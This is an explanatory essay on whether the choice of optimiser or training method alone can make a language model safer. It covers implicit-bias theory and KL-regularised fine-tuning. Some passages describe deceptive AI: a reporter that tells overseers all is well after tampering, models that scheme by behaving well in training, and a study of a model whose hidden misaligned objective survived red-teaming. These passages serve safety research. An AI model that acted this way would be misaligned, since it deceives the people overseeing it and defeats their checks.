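# Can the training method alone make one model safer than another? Shared objectives and the inductive bias of optimisers

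## What it means for two training methods to share an objective

Inductive bias is whatever makes neural network training produce one model rather than another when both would fit the training data equally well. It matters to AI safety because two such models may behave differently in use, and one of them may be dangerous. If so, a developer could make a model safer by changing the training method while keeping the same objective.

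A neural network turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output it gives depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large language model has billions of them. To train a network, developers choose a loss, or objective, which is a single number calculated on a set of training examples. The loss is high when the network's outputs are far from the desired ones and low when they are close. An algorithm then searches for weights that make the loss small.

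At each step of the search, a program computes the gradient, which gives how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight alone moved slightly. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples and moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam also rescales each weight's step according to the history of its gradients. Shampoo and Muon work on whole matrices of weights, so the change in one weight also depends on the gradients of other weights in the same matrix. A minimiser is a setting of the weights at which the loss is as low as it can go.

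The loss of a neural network has many low points. If it formed a smooth bowl with only one, every sound optimiser would eventually reach it, and the choice between them would affect only speed. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that, because the loss has many minima, different optimisers can lead to ones with different properties, and that researchers have paid too little attention to anything but speed. Implicit bias is the branch of theory concerned with which solution a procedure selects when the objective alone does not identify one (*Control Allocation in Neural Network Optimization*, 2026).

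"Training method" can mean just the optimiser or the whole training procedure, such as imitation of example answers, reinforcement learning from a reward, or training on people's preferences between answers. An experiment that compares optimisers can hold the rest of the procedure fixed, but this is seldom possible when comparing imitation with reinforcement learning, because the two normally use different data.

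### An example with two rules and one score

Suppose a company trains an assistant to answer questions, and human raters score the answers. In every training example, the rater likes the true answer best. An assistant that follows the rule "be truthful" then gives the same answers as one that follows "please the rater", so both have the same loss. More training on the same examples would not distinguish between them. The two assistants give different answers later, when a user asks a question whose true answer is unwelcome.

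The example simplifies one from Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, with an added "reporter" that answers questions about what is happening there. People label training cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. One possible reporter, the direct translator, takes its answers from the system's own prediction of events. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Wherever the person would be right, the two give the same answers and have the same loss, and they call it "not obvious" which of them gradient descent would find. If a thief tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that all is well.

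Christiano and colleagues point out that if the people who label the data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator copies those mistakes and gets a lower loss than the other reporter. This matters for any real case, because a bad result then comes from the objective and the data. Inductive bias can only decide between models whose losses are equal or nearly equal.

### Five senses of equivalence

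Calling two training methods equivalent can mean any of five things. The weakest is that both use the same loss function, such as the same penalty for a wrong word. The methods can still differ in almost everything else, including the size of the network, the length of the run, and how low the loss gets.

A stronger claim is that both methods have the same set of minimisers. This is true when they use the same loss, data and network, but it can also be true when their losses differ. For example, squared error and absolute error are both zero exactly when every prediction on the training data is correct, so they share their minimisers if the network can fit the data perfectly. The shared set does not determine which minimiser a training run reaches, or whether it reaches one.

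The next claim is that the finished models have reached the same loss. Such models can still disagree, even on the training data, because a loss is an average and two models can make their errors on different examples. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast how much share prices would swing. One pair, trained with SGD and Adam, had typical errors within 0.00002 of each other, but their predictions were 0.0593 apart on the same scale. These errors were measured on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. Many studies use held-out error in place of training loss, but models with equal training loss may have different held-out errors.

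Models may also give the same outputs on every training input, as the truthful and the pleasing assistant do, and still differ on other inputs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as a matter of definition, because developers estimate the training objective only on data from the training domain, and the objective therefore leaves performance on data from elsewhere underspecified. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much models vary in practice, using working systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. They repeated training with small arbitrary changes, such as a new seed (the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data). The resulting models had similar scores on held-out data, but in every application they examined,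 scores varied more on tests that departed from the training conditions.

The strongest claim is that two models give the same output on every possible input. Such models can differ only in properties of their weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) calls weights of this kind "observationally equivalent" and shows how to construct them. In a common type of network, each internal unit passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Multiplying the weights leading into a layer of such units by a positive number α, and dividing the weights leading out by α, leaves every output of the network unchanged.

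If one network with a single such unit has weights 1 and 1, and another has weights 10 and 0.1, both return any positive input unchanged. Adding 0.1 to every weight makes the first network return 1.21 times its input and the second 2.02 times. Training also affects them differently, because the rescaling divides the gradient for the incoming weights by α and multiplies the gradient for the outgoing weights by α. One step of SGD with the same data and step size is enough to make their outputs differ.

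*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares a less artificial pair of networks. Each turns a pixel's coordinates into its colour, so a single picture shows the network's output for the whole grid of inputs. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring, and it drew a skull. The researchers then used SGD to train a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull, which it did almost perfectly. Changing single weights in the bred network produced orderly variations, such as a wider mouth or a wink. In the SGD network, such changes produced meaningless distortions. This is good evidence that networks with nearly the same outputs can differ internally, but poor evidence about SGD as an optimiser, because the bred network had developed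 its structure gradually, under human selection and with no fixed target.

### Measures of safety

"Safer" can refer to three things, and a method may do well on one and badly on another. The most familiar is off-distribution behaviour, which is how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. D'Amour and colleagues measure this with stress tests. Some compare performance across subgroups of the data, some use data from a changed source, and some alter one feature of an input and check whether the output changes when it should not. For the assistant in the example, a tester could ask the same factual question twice, reversing the user's stated opinion the second time, and check whether the answer stays the same, as a truthful assistant's would.

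Safety may also mean that good behaviour withstands changes to the weights, whether from noise or from further training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, measured this for the removal of an unwanted ability. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, with Korean standing in for the dangerous ability, and an "oracle" of the same design on English alone. They then trained two students to copy the oracle's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students came to match the oracle almost exactly on English and Korean text. The researchers then trained each model on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. They found the same pattern in an arithmetic version, where multiplication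 and division were the abilities to remove.

The two students' outputs were about equally safe, but one student's safety would last much longer than the other's if someone retrained them. Lee and colleagues used the same matching procedure for both students, so the difference came from their starting weights.

Flatness, which means how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly, is an unreliable guide to behaviour on new inputs. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling the weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any output, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly. Flatness is relevant to how well a model resists weight noise of a given size, as the network with weights 10 and 0.1 illustrates, but only for the behaviour that the loss covers. To learn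 whether a refusal survives fine-tuning, a researcher has to fine-tune the model and test it.

The remaining measure is the goal behind the behaviour, which no test score shows directly. Arguments about scheming, where a model behaves well in training to pursue a different goal later, depend on this point and compare three kinds of model that all have perfect training scores. Ajeya Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes an imaginary company that corrects its model until it passes every safety test the staff can devise. Cotra calls the result "behavioral safety" and argues that a model could achieve it by working out what its overseers want to see.

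The difficulty also arises in practice. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to have a hidden misaligned objective. The model withstood black-box red-teaming, in which testers try to expose a fault using only the model's inputs and outputs. Evidence about a model's goals has to come at least partly from elsewhere, such as its internal workings or what is known of its training.

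### Sources of inductive bias

The optimiser is one of several sources of inductive bias. Another is the architecture, because a network's design and size limit which functions it can represent before training begins. Pascanu and colleagues distinguish these realisable functions from the reachable ones, a smaller set that depends on the optimiser, the data and the rest of the training protocol.

Starting weights matter too, though their influence can fade. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), how fast it fades depends on the number of updates, the step size, the batch size and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), so the number of passes through the data is a poor guide to how much influence remains. The order of the data also matters. Because one seed often sets both the starting weights and the data order, comparing seeds usually doesn't separate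 their effects.

An optimiser's effect also depends on the network's parameterisation, meaning how its weights define the function it computes. Adam sets its steps separately for each weight, so rescaling the weights can change what Adam does next even if every output stays the same. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a statement about an optimiser's bias incomplete unless it specifies the parameterisation. To say that Adam prefers a certain kind of solution is at best shorthand for a claim about Adam on a particular kind of network.

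Step size and stopping time also affect which model training produces. Cortesi and colleagues took a small network that SGD had trained until it seemed to have settled, and continued training with a step size ten times smaller. The loss kept falling, and the curvature around the weights rose to about three times its earlier level. The network had not been at a minimum, because the larger steps had kept it out of narrower regions. If training had stopped before the step size was reduced, the developers would have had a different model. Developers often make such choices for convenience, but D'Amour and colleagues warn that initialisation schemes and step-size schedules can determine real-world behaviour even when they don't affect held-out scores.

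### Controls for crediting a difference to the optimiser

With so many sources at work, a difference between a model from SGD and a model from Adam is not yet a finding about SGD and Adam. An experiment needs the following before it can credit the difference to the optimiser:

- the same objective, including any penalty on the size of the weights;
- the same training data, preferably in the same order;
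- the same architecture, in the same parameterisation;
- the same starting weights;
- matched loss at the moment of comparison;
- settings tuned for each optimiser separately;
- a difference between optimisers that is larger than the difference between seeds.

A step size that suits SGD can be a poor one for Adam, so giving every optimiser the same value can make a comparison unfair. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that published rankings of optimisers can reverse when researchers change the range of settings they search. With suitable settings, Adam can approximate SGD with momentum (a version that carries over part of the previous step), so a search that excludes those settings puts Adam at a disadvantage. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) concludes that the tuning procedure is part of the training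 algorithm, and that a fair comparison tunes every algorithm towards the same goal. Strictly, then, an experiment compares SGD tuned in one way with Adam tuned in another.

The share-price study by Cortesi and colleagues nearly meets the whole list. The researchers trained four architectures with each of SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned each combination separately, and repeated each with 13 seeds. To rule out chance, they retrained every combination from three shared sets of starting weights, with the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, predictions from two optimisers were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than predictions from repeated runs with one optimiser. The exception was Adam against Muon on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The optimisers' predictions differed by 5 to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the models' errors differed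 by less than 0.7% of it.

Two of the study's controls could have been tighter. The researchers tuned weight decay, so its strength may have differed between optimisers, and they matched the models on held-out error instead of training loss. The task is also noisy, and simple linear formulas forecast about as well as the networks, which leaves unusual room for different functions to get the same score. The study measured forecasts and the trading they would lead to, but did not test any of the three measures of safety.

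## Mathematical results on which minimum an optimiser reaches

For simple models, researchers can calculate which minimum an optimiser will reach. In these calculations, "training method" means only the rule for changing the weights. The loss, data, model and starting weights stay the same.

### A model with two features

Suppose an assistant decides whether to state a claim from two numbers: how true the claim is, and how much the human rater approves of it. It multiplies truth by a weight w₁ and approval by a weight w₂, adds the results, and states the claim if the total is positive. The training data consist of one example, a claim with truth 2 and approval 1, for which the output should be 1. The loss is half the squared error, so it is zero whenever

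2w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. The pair (0.5, 0) uses truth alone, and (0, 1) uses approval alone.

Both weights start at zero. The gradient is the model's error multiplied by (2, 1), so each step of gradient descent changes w₁ by twice as much as w₂, and training ends at (0.4, 0.2), where the loss is zero. Sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam, uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so it changes both weights by the same amount. If its steps shrink as it nears a solution, it ends at (1/3, 1/3), where the loss is also zero.

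A user then asks about a true but unwelcome claim, with truth 1 and approval −1.5. The model trained by gradient descent outputs 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and states the claim. The model trained by sign descent outputs 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 and withholds it, so gradient descent gave the safer model in this case.

If the scales are swapped, so that the training example has truth 1 and approval 2, gradient descent ends at (0.2, 0.4) and sign descent again ends at (1/3, 1/3). For a claim with truth 1.5 and approval −1, gradient descent's model outputs −0.1 and withholds the claim, while sign descent's model outputs +1/6 and states it. Gradient descent gives more weight to whichever feature had the larger value in training, while sign descent weights both equally, so neither rule is inherently safer.

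The scale of a feature is often arbitrary, like the choice between metres and feet. If the developer in the original problem divides every truth value by four, in both training and use, the claims stay the same, but the outputs on the unwelcome claim become −1.1 for gradient descent and −5/6 for sign descent. Both models now withhold that claim, and the gradient descent model's output is further from the right answer.

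The starting weights and the data can matter more than the optimiser. If training starts at (0, 1), the loss is already zero, so neither optimiser changes the weights, and the assistant relies on approval alone. If the developer adds the unwelcome claim to the original training data with a desired output of 1, only the weights (0.625, −0.25) fit both examples, so any optimiser that succeeds in minimising the loss reaches them.

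### Why gradient descent finds the nearest solution

Of all the solutions to the original problem, (0.4, 0.2) is the closest to the starting point. In a linear model with squared error, the gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent can move the weights only in directions that combine those inputs. In the example, it can move only along the line through (2, 1). Any two solutions give the same outputs on every training input, so the difference between them is at right angles to all of those inputs. Gradient descent therefore meets the set of solutions at a right angle, at the point nearest the start.

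*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) states that when training starts from zero and the data leave the weights underdetermined, gradient descent on squared error converges to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. The Euclidean norm is the ordinary length of the weight vector, and the max-norm is the size of its largest weight. Gradient descent's solution has the smaller Euclidean norm (0.447 against 0.471), while sign descent's has the smaller max-norm (0.333 against 0.4).

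When sign descent starts at zero and has a single training example, it always ends at a solution with the smallest max-norm. With several examples, the signs can change during training, and the result may then also depend on the step sizes.

### Steepest descent under different norms

The link between optimisers and norms is more general. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, derive several optimisers from one recipe, called steepest descent. Near the current weights, a step Δ changes the loss by about g·Δ, where g is the gradient. That estimate alone would favour an infinitely long step, so the recipe adds a charge for size and takes the step that minimises

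g·Δ + (λ/2)‖Δ‖².

Here ‖Δ‖ is the norm of the step, and λ sets how heavily it is penalised. The choice of norm can change the direction of the step. In the two-feature example, the step of Euclidean length 1 that lowers the loss fastest points along (2, 1). If instead no weight may change by more than 1, the fastest step is (1, 1). The Euclidean norm therefore gives gradient descent, and the max-norm gives sign descent.

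Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the averages cover only the current step, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its absolute value. This leaves only the sign of each entry, so Adam without averaging is sign descent.

Most of a language model's weights form matrices. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the Frobenius norm is the Euclidean norm of the matrix's entries. Steepest descent under the spectral norm keeps the directions in the gradient matrix but sets every non-zero singular value to 1, so a weak pattern in the gradient changes the weights as much as a strong one. Bernstein and Newhouse show that Shampoo does exactly this when it uses only the current gradient.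 Muon does approximately the same to a running average of gradients.

| Norm | What it measures in a step | Resulting step | Related optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean or Frobenius | Overall length | Proportional to the gradient | SGD |
| Max-norm | Largest change to any weight | Equal changes, with the gradient's signs | Adam |
| Spectral | Largest stretch by the matrix of changes | The gradient's directions, all at equal strength | Shampoo, Muon |

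For Adam and Shampoo, the correspondence is exact only with averaging switched off. Bernstein and Newhouse view averaging as a way to smooth out noise from small batches, but say its precise role may still be an open problem. They also propose that developers choose a norm for each layer based on what the layer does, to make training faster and more stable. This would also let developers choose an optimiser's bias deliberately.

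### The largest margin in classification

A model that sorts inputs into two classes usually trains on a loss that never reaches zero. The logistic loss, for example, is log(1 + e^−z), where z is the model's output, signed so that a positive value means the right class. This loss keeps falling as z grows. If the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weights classify every training example correctly, doubling those weights lowers the loss further. Training then increases the weights without limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that what matters in this case is the direction of the weights, meaning their proportions. The direction also determines which class each input gets.

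The margin is the smallest z among the training examples, divided by the norm of the weights. It measures how far the model is from misclassifying its hardest example. The largest possible margin depends on the choice of norm, and the classifier that achieves it often does too.

Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin in the Euclidean norm. They assume a linear model, separable data, a smooth loss that falls off exponentially, and a fixed step size below a certain limit. Unlike in the squared-error example, the starting weights don't affect the final direction. The proof depends on the exponential fall-off. When all the outputs are large, an example with output z influences the gradient roughly in proportion to e^−z, so one with z = 10 counts about 150 times as much as one with z = 15. Eventually only the hardest examples, those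 with the smallest z, have any noticeable influence, and they alone determine the direction in which the weights grow.

Convergence to the largest-margin direction is very slow. After t steps, the distance from it is usually about 1/log t, while the loss is about 1/t. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar slow change when they trained an image classifier. Between passes 400 and 4,000 through the data, the training error fell from 0.07% to zero and the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, although the held-out loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18.

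*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam converges to the largest margin in the max-norm. The result again requires a linear model and separable data. It also requires that Adam compute every gradient on the whole dataset, that its step sizes shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit, and that no entry of the first gradient be zero. With suitable step sizes, the gap to the largest margin shrinks as an inverse power of the number of steps, much faster than for gradient descent.

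The difference can change the two-feature assistant's decisions. If its single training example is treated as a classification example, the direction (2, 1) gives the largest Euclidean margin and (1, 1) gives the largest max-norm margin. The two classifiers again make opposite decisions on the unwelcome claim. Soudry and colleagues show a comparable effect on a small dataset with one feature multiplied by 20. After two million passes, Adam and gradient descent both classified every training example correctly, but Adam's weights were not approaching the direction with the largest Euclidean margin.

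*Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extended the theory to more than two classes, where the weights form a matrix. It proved that spectral descent, the spectral-norm method in the table, tends to the largest margin in the spectral norm. The theorem requires a linear model, separable data of bounded size and decreasing step sizes. A later version of the paper, *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, also covers methods with momentum, including Muon.

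### How implementation details change the bias

Each of these theorems describes a simplified optimiser, and small practical details can change the result. Adam divides by a number that may be close to zero, so programmers add a small constant to that number, by default 10⁻⁸ in the PyTorch library. Zhang and colleagues leave the constant out because practical training seldom runs long enough for it to matter. But on separable data the gradients shrink towards zero. Once they are far below the constant, Adam divides every entry by nearly the same number, and its steps become proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent.

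Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long this takes. If step sizes shrink as 1/√t, the number of steps before Adam's updates resemble gradient descent's grows as the square of log(1/ε), where ε is the constant in Adam's denominator. At that point the classifier still has nearly the largest max-norm margin. The number of steps before it gets close to the largest Euclidean margin grows much faster, as a power of 1/ε. If step sizes shrink as 1/t, that number is exponential in a power of 1/ε. So for most practical purposes, the max-norm result is the relevant one for full-batch Adam. They also found that the late change can make the classifier better or worse on new data, even though its training error is zero throughout.

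Batch size can also affect which solution an optimiser reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, converges to the largest Euclidean margin. On other datasets, the norm whose margin it maximises depends on the data. Signum, a relative of sign descent that uses momentum, tends towards the largest max-norm margin at every batch size.

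The gap between theory and practice is wider for Muon. Setting the singular values exactly to 1 takes a lot of computation, so Muon approximates it. It divides the gradient matrix by its norm plus a constant, 10⁻⁷ by default, then applies a polynomial five times, which brings the singular values roughly to 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that Muon with these two steps tends to the largest Frobenius margin on a linear classifier, as gradient descent does. When the gradient is far below the constant, the polynomial's input is tiny, and because the polynomial is nearly linear near zero, its output is nearly proportional to the gradient. The remaining differences from gradient descent add up to a finite amount while the weights grow without limit, so the final direction is the same.

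Wu and colleagues illustrate the point with a single training example, a two-by-two matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The smallest weights that produce an output of 1 have the diagonal (0.4, 0.2) in the Frobenius norm and (1/3, 1/3) in the spectral norm, the same numbers as in the two-feature model. If the constant is zero but the polynomial is still applied five times, the weight on the larger feature is between 5/9 and 3/4 of the weight on the smaller one, which matches neither norm. Wu and colleagues could restore the spectral margin by applying the polynomial more times as training went on, but for Muon's own polynomial their proof also needs a constant that varies with the gradient.

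Two versions of the same optimiser can therefore have different biases, even on a linear model. Muon converges towards the maximum spectral margin if it sets the singular values of its updates exactly to 1, but towards the maximum Frobenius margin with its usual polynomial and constant.

### Step size, noise and flatness

The size of the steps can also influence which minimum training reaches. The usual standard of comparison is gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Barrett and Dherin, in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2021), showed that gradient descent with step size h closely follows gradient flow on a modified loss,

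L + (h/4)‖∇L‖²,

where ‖∇L‖ is the Euclidean norm of the gradient. Training with finite steps thus acts as if the objective included a penalty on steep regions.

The penalty arises because gradient descent takes straight steps, while gradient flow follows a curved path. One step of gradient descent moves the weights by −h∇L. Gradient flow run for time h ends at a slightly different place because the gradient changes along the way. The difference is about (h²/2)H∇L, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Adding −(h/2)H∇L to the flow's velocity cancels this difference. This correction is the negative gradient of (h/4)‖∇L‖², so it has the same effect as adding that term to the loss.

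In the two-feature model, the squared gradient is ten times the loss, so the modified loss is (1 + 2.5h)L. Its slopes point the same way as those of L, so the step size has no effect on where training ends. In a non-linear model, the step size can affect the endpoint. Suppose the one-unit network whose weights were 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1 after rescaling, is trained to output 1 when the input is 1. If its weights are a and b, the penalty is proportional to (ab − 1)²(a² + b²), which for the same error is about 50 times larger near (10, 0.1) than near (1, 1). Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, while each step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − h²(ab − 1)². Moderate steps therefore make the two weights more nearly equal in size, although the final function is the same.

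At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero too, and the modified loss cannot favour one minimiser over another. It can affect which minimum training reaches only by changing the path training takes.

Large steps can also prevent gradient descent from settling at some minima. If the loss has curvature c in some direction near a minimum, each step with step size h multiplies the remaining distance in that direction by 1 − hc. When hc is greater than 2, the distance grows. For the one-unit network, the largest curvature is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so gradient descent with step size 0.1 can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

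Random batches add noise to the gradient. Pascanu and colleagues describe an older argument that this noise keeps SGD out of narrow minima, and that models in wider minima do better on new data. They also discuss work that finds different implicit penalties in full-batch and random-batch training.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is an optimiser designed to find flat minima. At each step it moves the weights a fixed distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This is meant to lower the highest loss within distance ρ of the current weights. When ρ is small, that highest loss is about L + ρ‖∇L‖, which is closely related to Barrett and Dherin's modified loss. Zeroth-order optimisers, which estimate slopes from loss values at randomly shifted weights, in effect lower an average of the loss over nearby weights.

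The rescaling argument of Dinh and colleagues is a serious objection to SAM's idea of flatness. Rescaling makes the one-unit network far more sensitive to small shifts in its weights, so SAM would treat the rescaled network as much worse, even though it gives the same output as the original for every input. SAM may still change behaviour in a larger network, where flat and sharp minima can also compute different functions.

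### Rewriting an optimiser's bias as part of the objective

In several of these cases, a developer could get the same result by changing the objective instead of the optimiser. Suppose the developer adds a small penalty on the Euclidean norm, (μ/2)(w₁² + w₂²), to the loss in the original two-feature problem. The new objective has a single minimum, at (2, 1)/(5 + μ), so sign descent with shrinking steps ends there too. With μ = 0.01, the weights are (0.3992, 0.1996), and the assistant states the unwelcome claim. A small penalty on the max-norm would instead lead both optimisers to weights close to (1/3, 1/3).

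The same is true of separable classification. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for logistic-type losses, the minimisers approach the classifier with the largest margin in a given norm as the strength of a penalty on that norm shrinks to zero. Gradient descent without a penalty therefore reaches the same classifier as any optimiser that finds the minimum with a vanishing Euclidean penalty.

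Whether the training method alone can make a model safer is therefore partly a matter of description. If one developer switches from Adam to gradient descent and another keeps Adam but adds a penalty, they could end up with the same model, though only the second has changed the objective. When a suitable penalty exists, it may be the better choice, because its effect does not depend on details such as the constant in Adam's formula.

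This rewriting is useful only if a developer could write down the added penalty before training. If any penalty were allowed, someone who already had the finished model could penalise distance from its weights and "explain" any result.

Even when an optimiser's bias can be described as a penalty added to the loss, the match is often only approximate. Soudry and colleagues note that a penalty of fixed strength generally does not give a largest-margin classifier. Barrett and Dherin's formula is accurate only for small steps, and errors can build up over a long run.

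In other cases, there may be no single penalty term that reproduces the optimiser's effect. AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, can end in a direction that depends on the starting weights and the step size, so a penalty that ignores both cannot reproduce it. Adam run on one example at a time needs a norm that depends on the dataset. Adam with its usual constant tends towards one margin early in training and another much later, so a fixed penalty could match it at best for part of the run. Pascanu and colleagues also cite experimental work in which a penalty that did not use gradients could not easily replace the optimiser's regularising effect.

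### What the theorems leave open for large networks

Researchers have extended some of the margin theorems above from linear models to certain neural networks. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports that gradient descent with exponential loss has the same bias in deep linear networks, which have many layers but can compute only linear functions. *Position* (2026) describes an extension to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a power of that number. It also reports that, in experiments on small image datasets, margins kept growing after the training error reached zero.

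Results for non-linear networks are weaker than those for linear models. In their review of earlier work, Fan and colleagues describe convergence to points that satisfy the standard mathematical conditions for a largest margin (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions). In a non-linear network, a point can meet these conditions without having the largest margin. Soudry and colleagues add that non-linear networks can have many equivalent largest-margin solutions. Safety depends most on the function a network computes, and they note that it is generally unclear how a preference for small weights translates into a preference for certain functions.

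Language models also violate the theorems' assumptions. The same opening words can continue differently in different documents, so the training text is not separable in the required sense, and the loss cannot approach zero unless the model memorises each document. Developers also use random batches and stop after a finite number of steps, while the theorems describe the limit of infinitely many steps. The results on Adam's constant show that a model can be far from that limit for a very long time.

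A large margin does not guarantee safe behaviour. According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), infinitely many directions can fit the training data when there are more features than examples, and only some of them generalise well. The survey uses standard bounds to explain why a classifier with a large margin should generalise well. But these bounds assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, so they give no assurance about how a model will handle an unwelcome truth if the training data contained no such cases.

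The most serious difficulty is that the two-feature model fixes its features, truth and approval, and their scales before training. Those scales determined which optimiser produced the safer assistant. A language model receives text, with no input labelled truth or approval. If it represents these things at all, it learns to do so in training, which also determines their scales inside the network. Pascanu and colleagues found that the optimiser affects the representations small networks learn. To predict which optimiser would give more weight to truth, a researcher would need to know how large each feature becomes inside the network, and none of these theorems provides that.

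## Fine-tuning methods with the same optimal policy, and the dispute over their safety

Researchers can prove more about large language models if they ignore the weights and consider only the probabilities of a model's answers. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of every possible answer to each prompt. Some forms of reinforcement learning, supervised training and simple filtering have the same optimal policy, yet researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning is more dangerous than the others. "Training method" here means the whole procedure, not just the optimiser.

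### Reward with a penalty for changing the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that can already write fluent text. People choose between pairs of its answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Usually they also subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model they started from. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

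Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

Here π(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y, π₀(y) is the reference model's probability, and r(y) is the reward. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the reference model, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

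To find the best policy, multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Solving this equation for r(y) and putting the answer into the objective gives

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*),

where KL(π‖π*) is the divergence of the model from π*. No choice of π changes the first term. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

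Suppose a user asks for the usual dose of a common painkiller. Raters give no reward for declining to help and a reward of 1 for stating the dose, with or without a warning about alcohol. With β = 1, the calculation is:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: declines | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.36 |
| B: gives the dose | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.48 |
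| C: gives the dose and a warning | 0.1 | 1 | 0.272 | 0.16 |

The optimal policy scores 0.52, which is its average reward of 0.64 minus a penalty of 0.12. The reference model scores 0.40. A model that always gives B scores −0.20, because its reward is 1 and its penalty is 1.20.

B and C have the same reward, so B stays three times as likely as C, as it was in the reference model. Without the penalty, every mixture of B and C would be optimal. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal probability of A also approaches zero, while those of B and C approach 0.75 and 0.25. The penalty therefore picks one policy out of many with equal reward, just as a vanishing penalty on the weights picks one classifier out of many that fit the data.

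### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. A Bayesian starts with prior probabilities, multiplies each by the strength of the evidence for it, and rescales the results. The reference model supplies the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence. In the example, the evidence favours B over A by a factor of about 2.7, which raises the odds of B against A from 1:2 to about 1.4:1. A weaker penalty makes the update stronger, so training with β = 0.02 should have the same effect as seeing that evidence 50 times.

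Korbak and colleagues use this interpretation to explain why developers need the penalty. If training maximises reward alone, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. This happens even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly and training explores every possible answer. The penalty changes the problem from finding the highest-scoring answers to matching a target distribution.

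The choice of target is then separate from the method of reaching it. Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer can also approach the target by filtering the reference model's answers. In the example, the filter would always accept B and C, accept A with probability 0.37, and have the model draw a new answer after each rejection. Users would see A, B and C with probabilities 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, as if training had reached its optimum. But anyone who obtained the weights could remove the filter and recover the reference model, so the two systems may differ in their safety against tampering even if they are equally safe in use.

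### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that appeared in 2023, aims at the same policy without a separate reward model. It relies on the same rearranged equation as the proof above:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z.

Every policy that gives all answers a nonzero probability is optimal for some reward, and we can calculate that reward by comparing the policy with the reference model.

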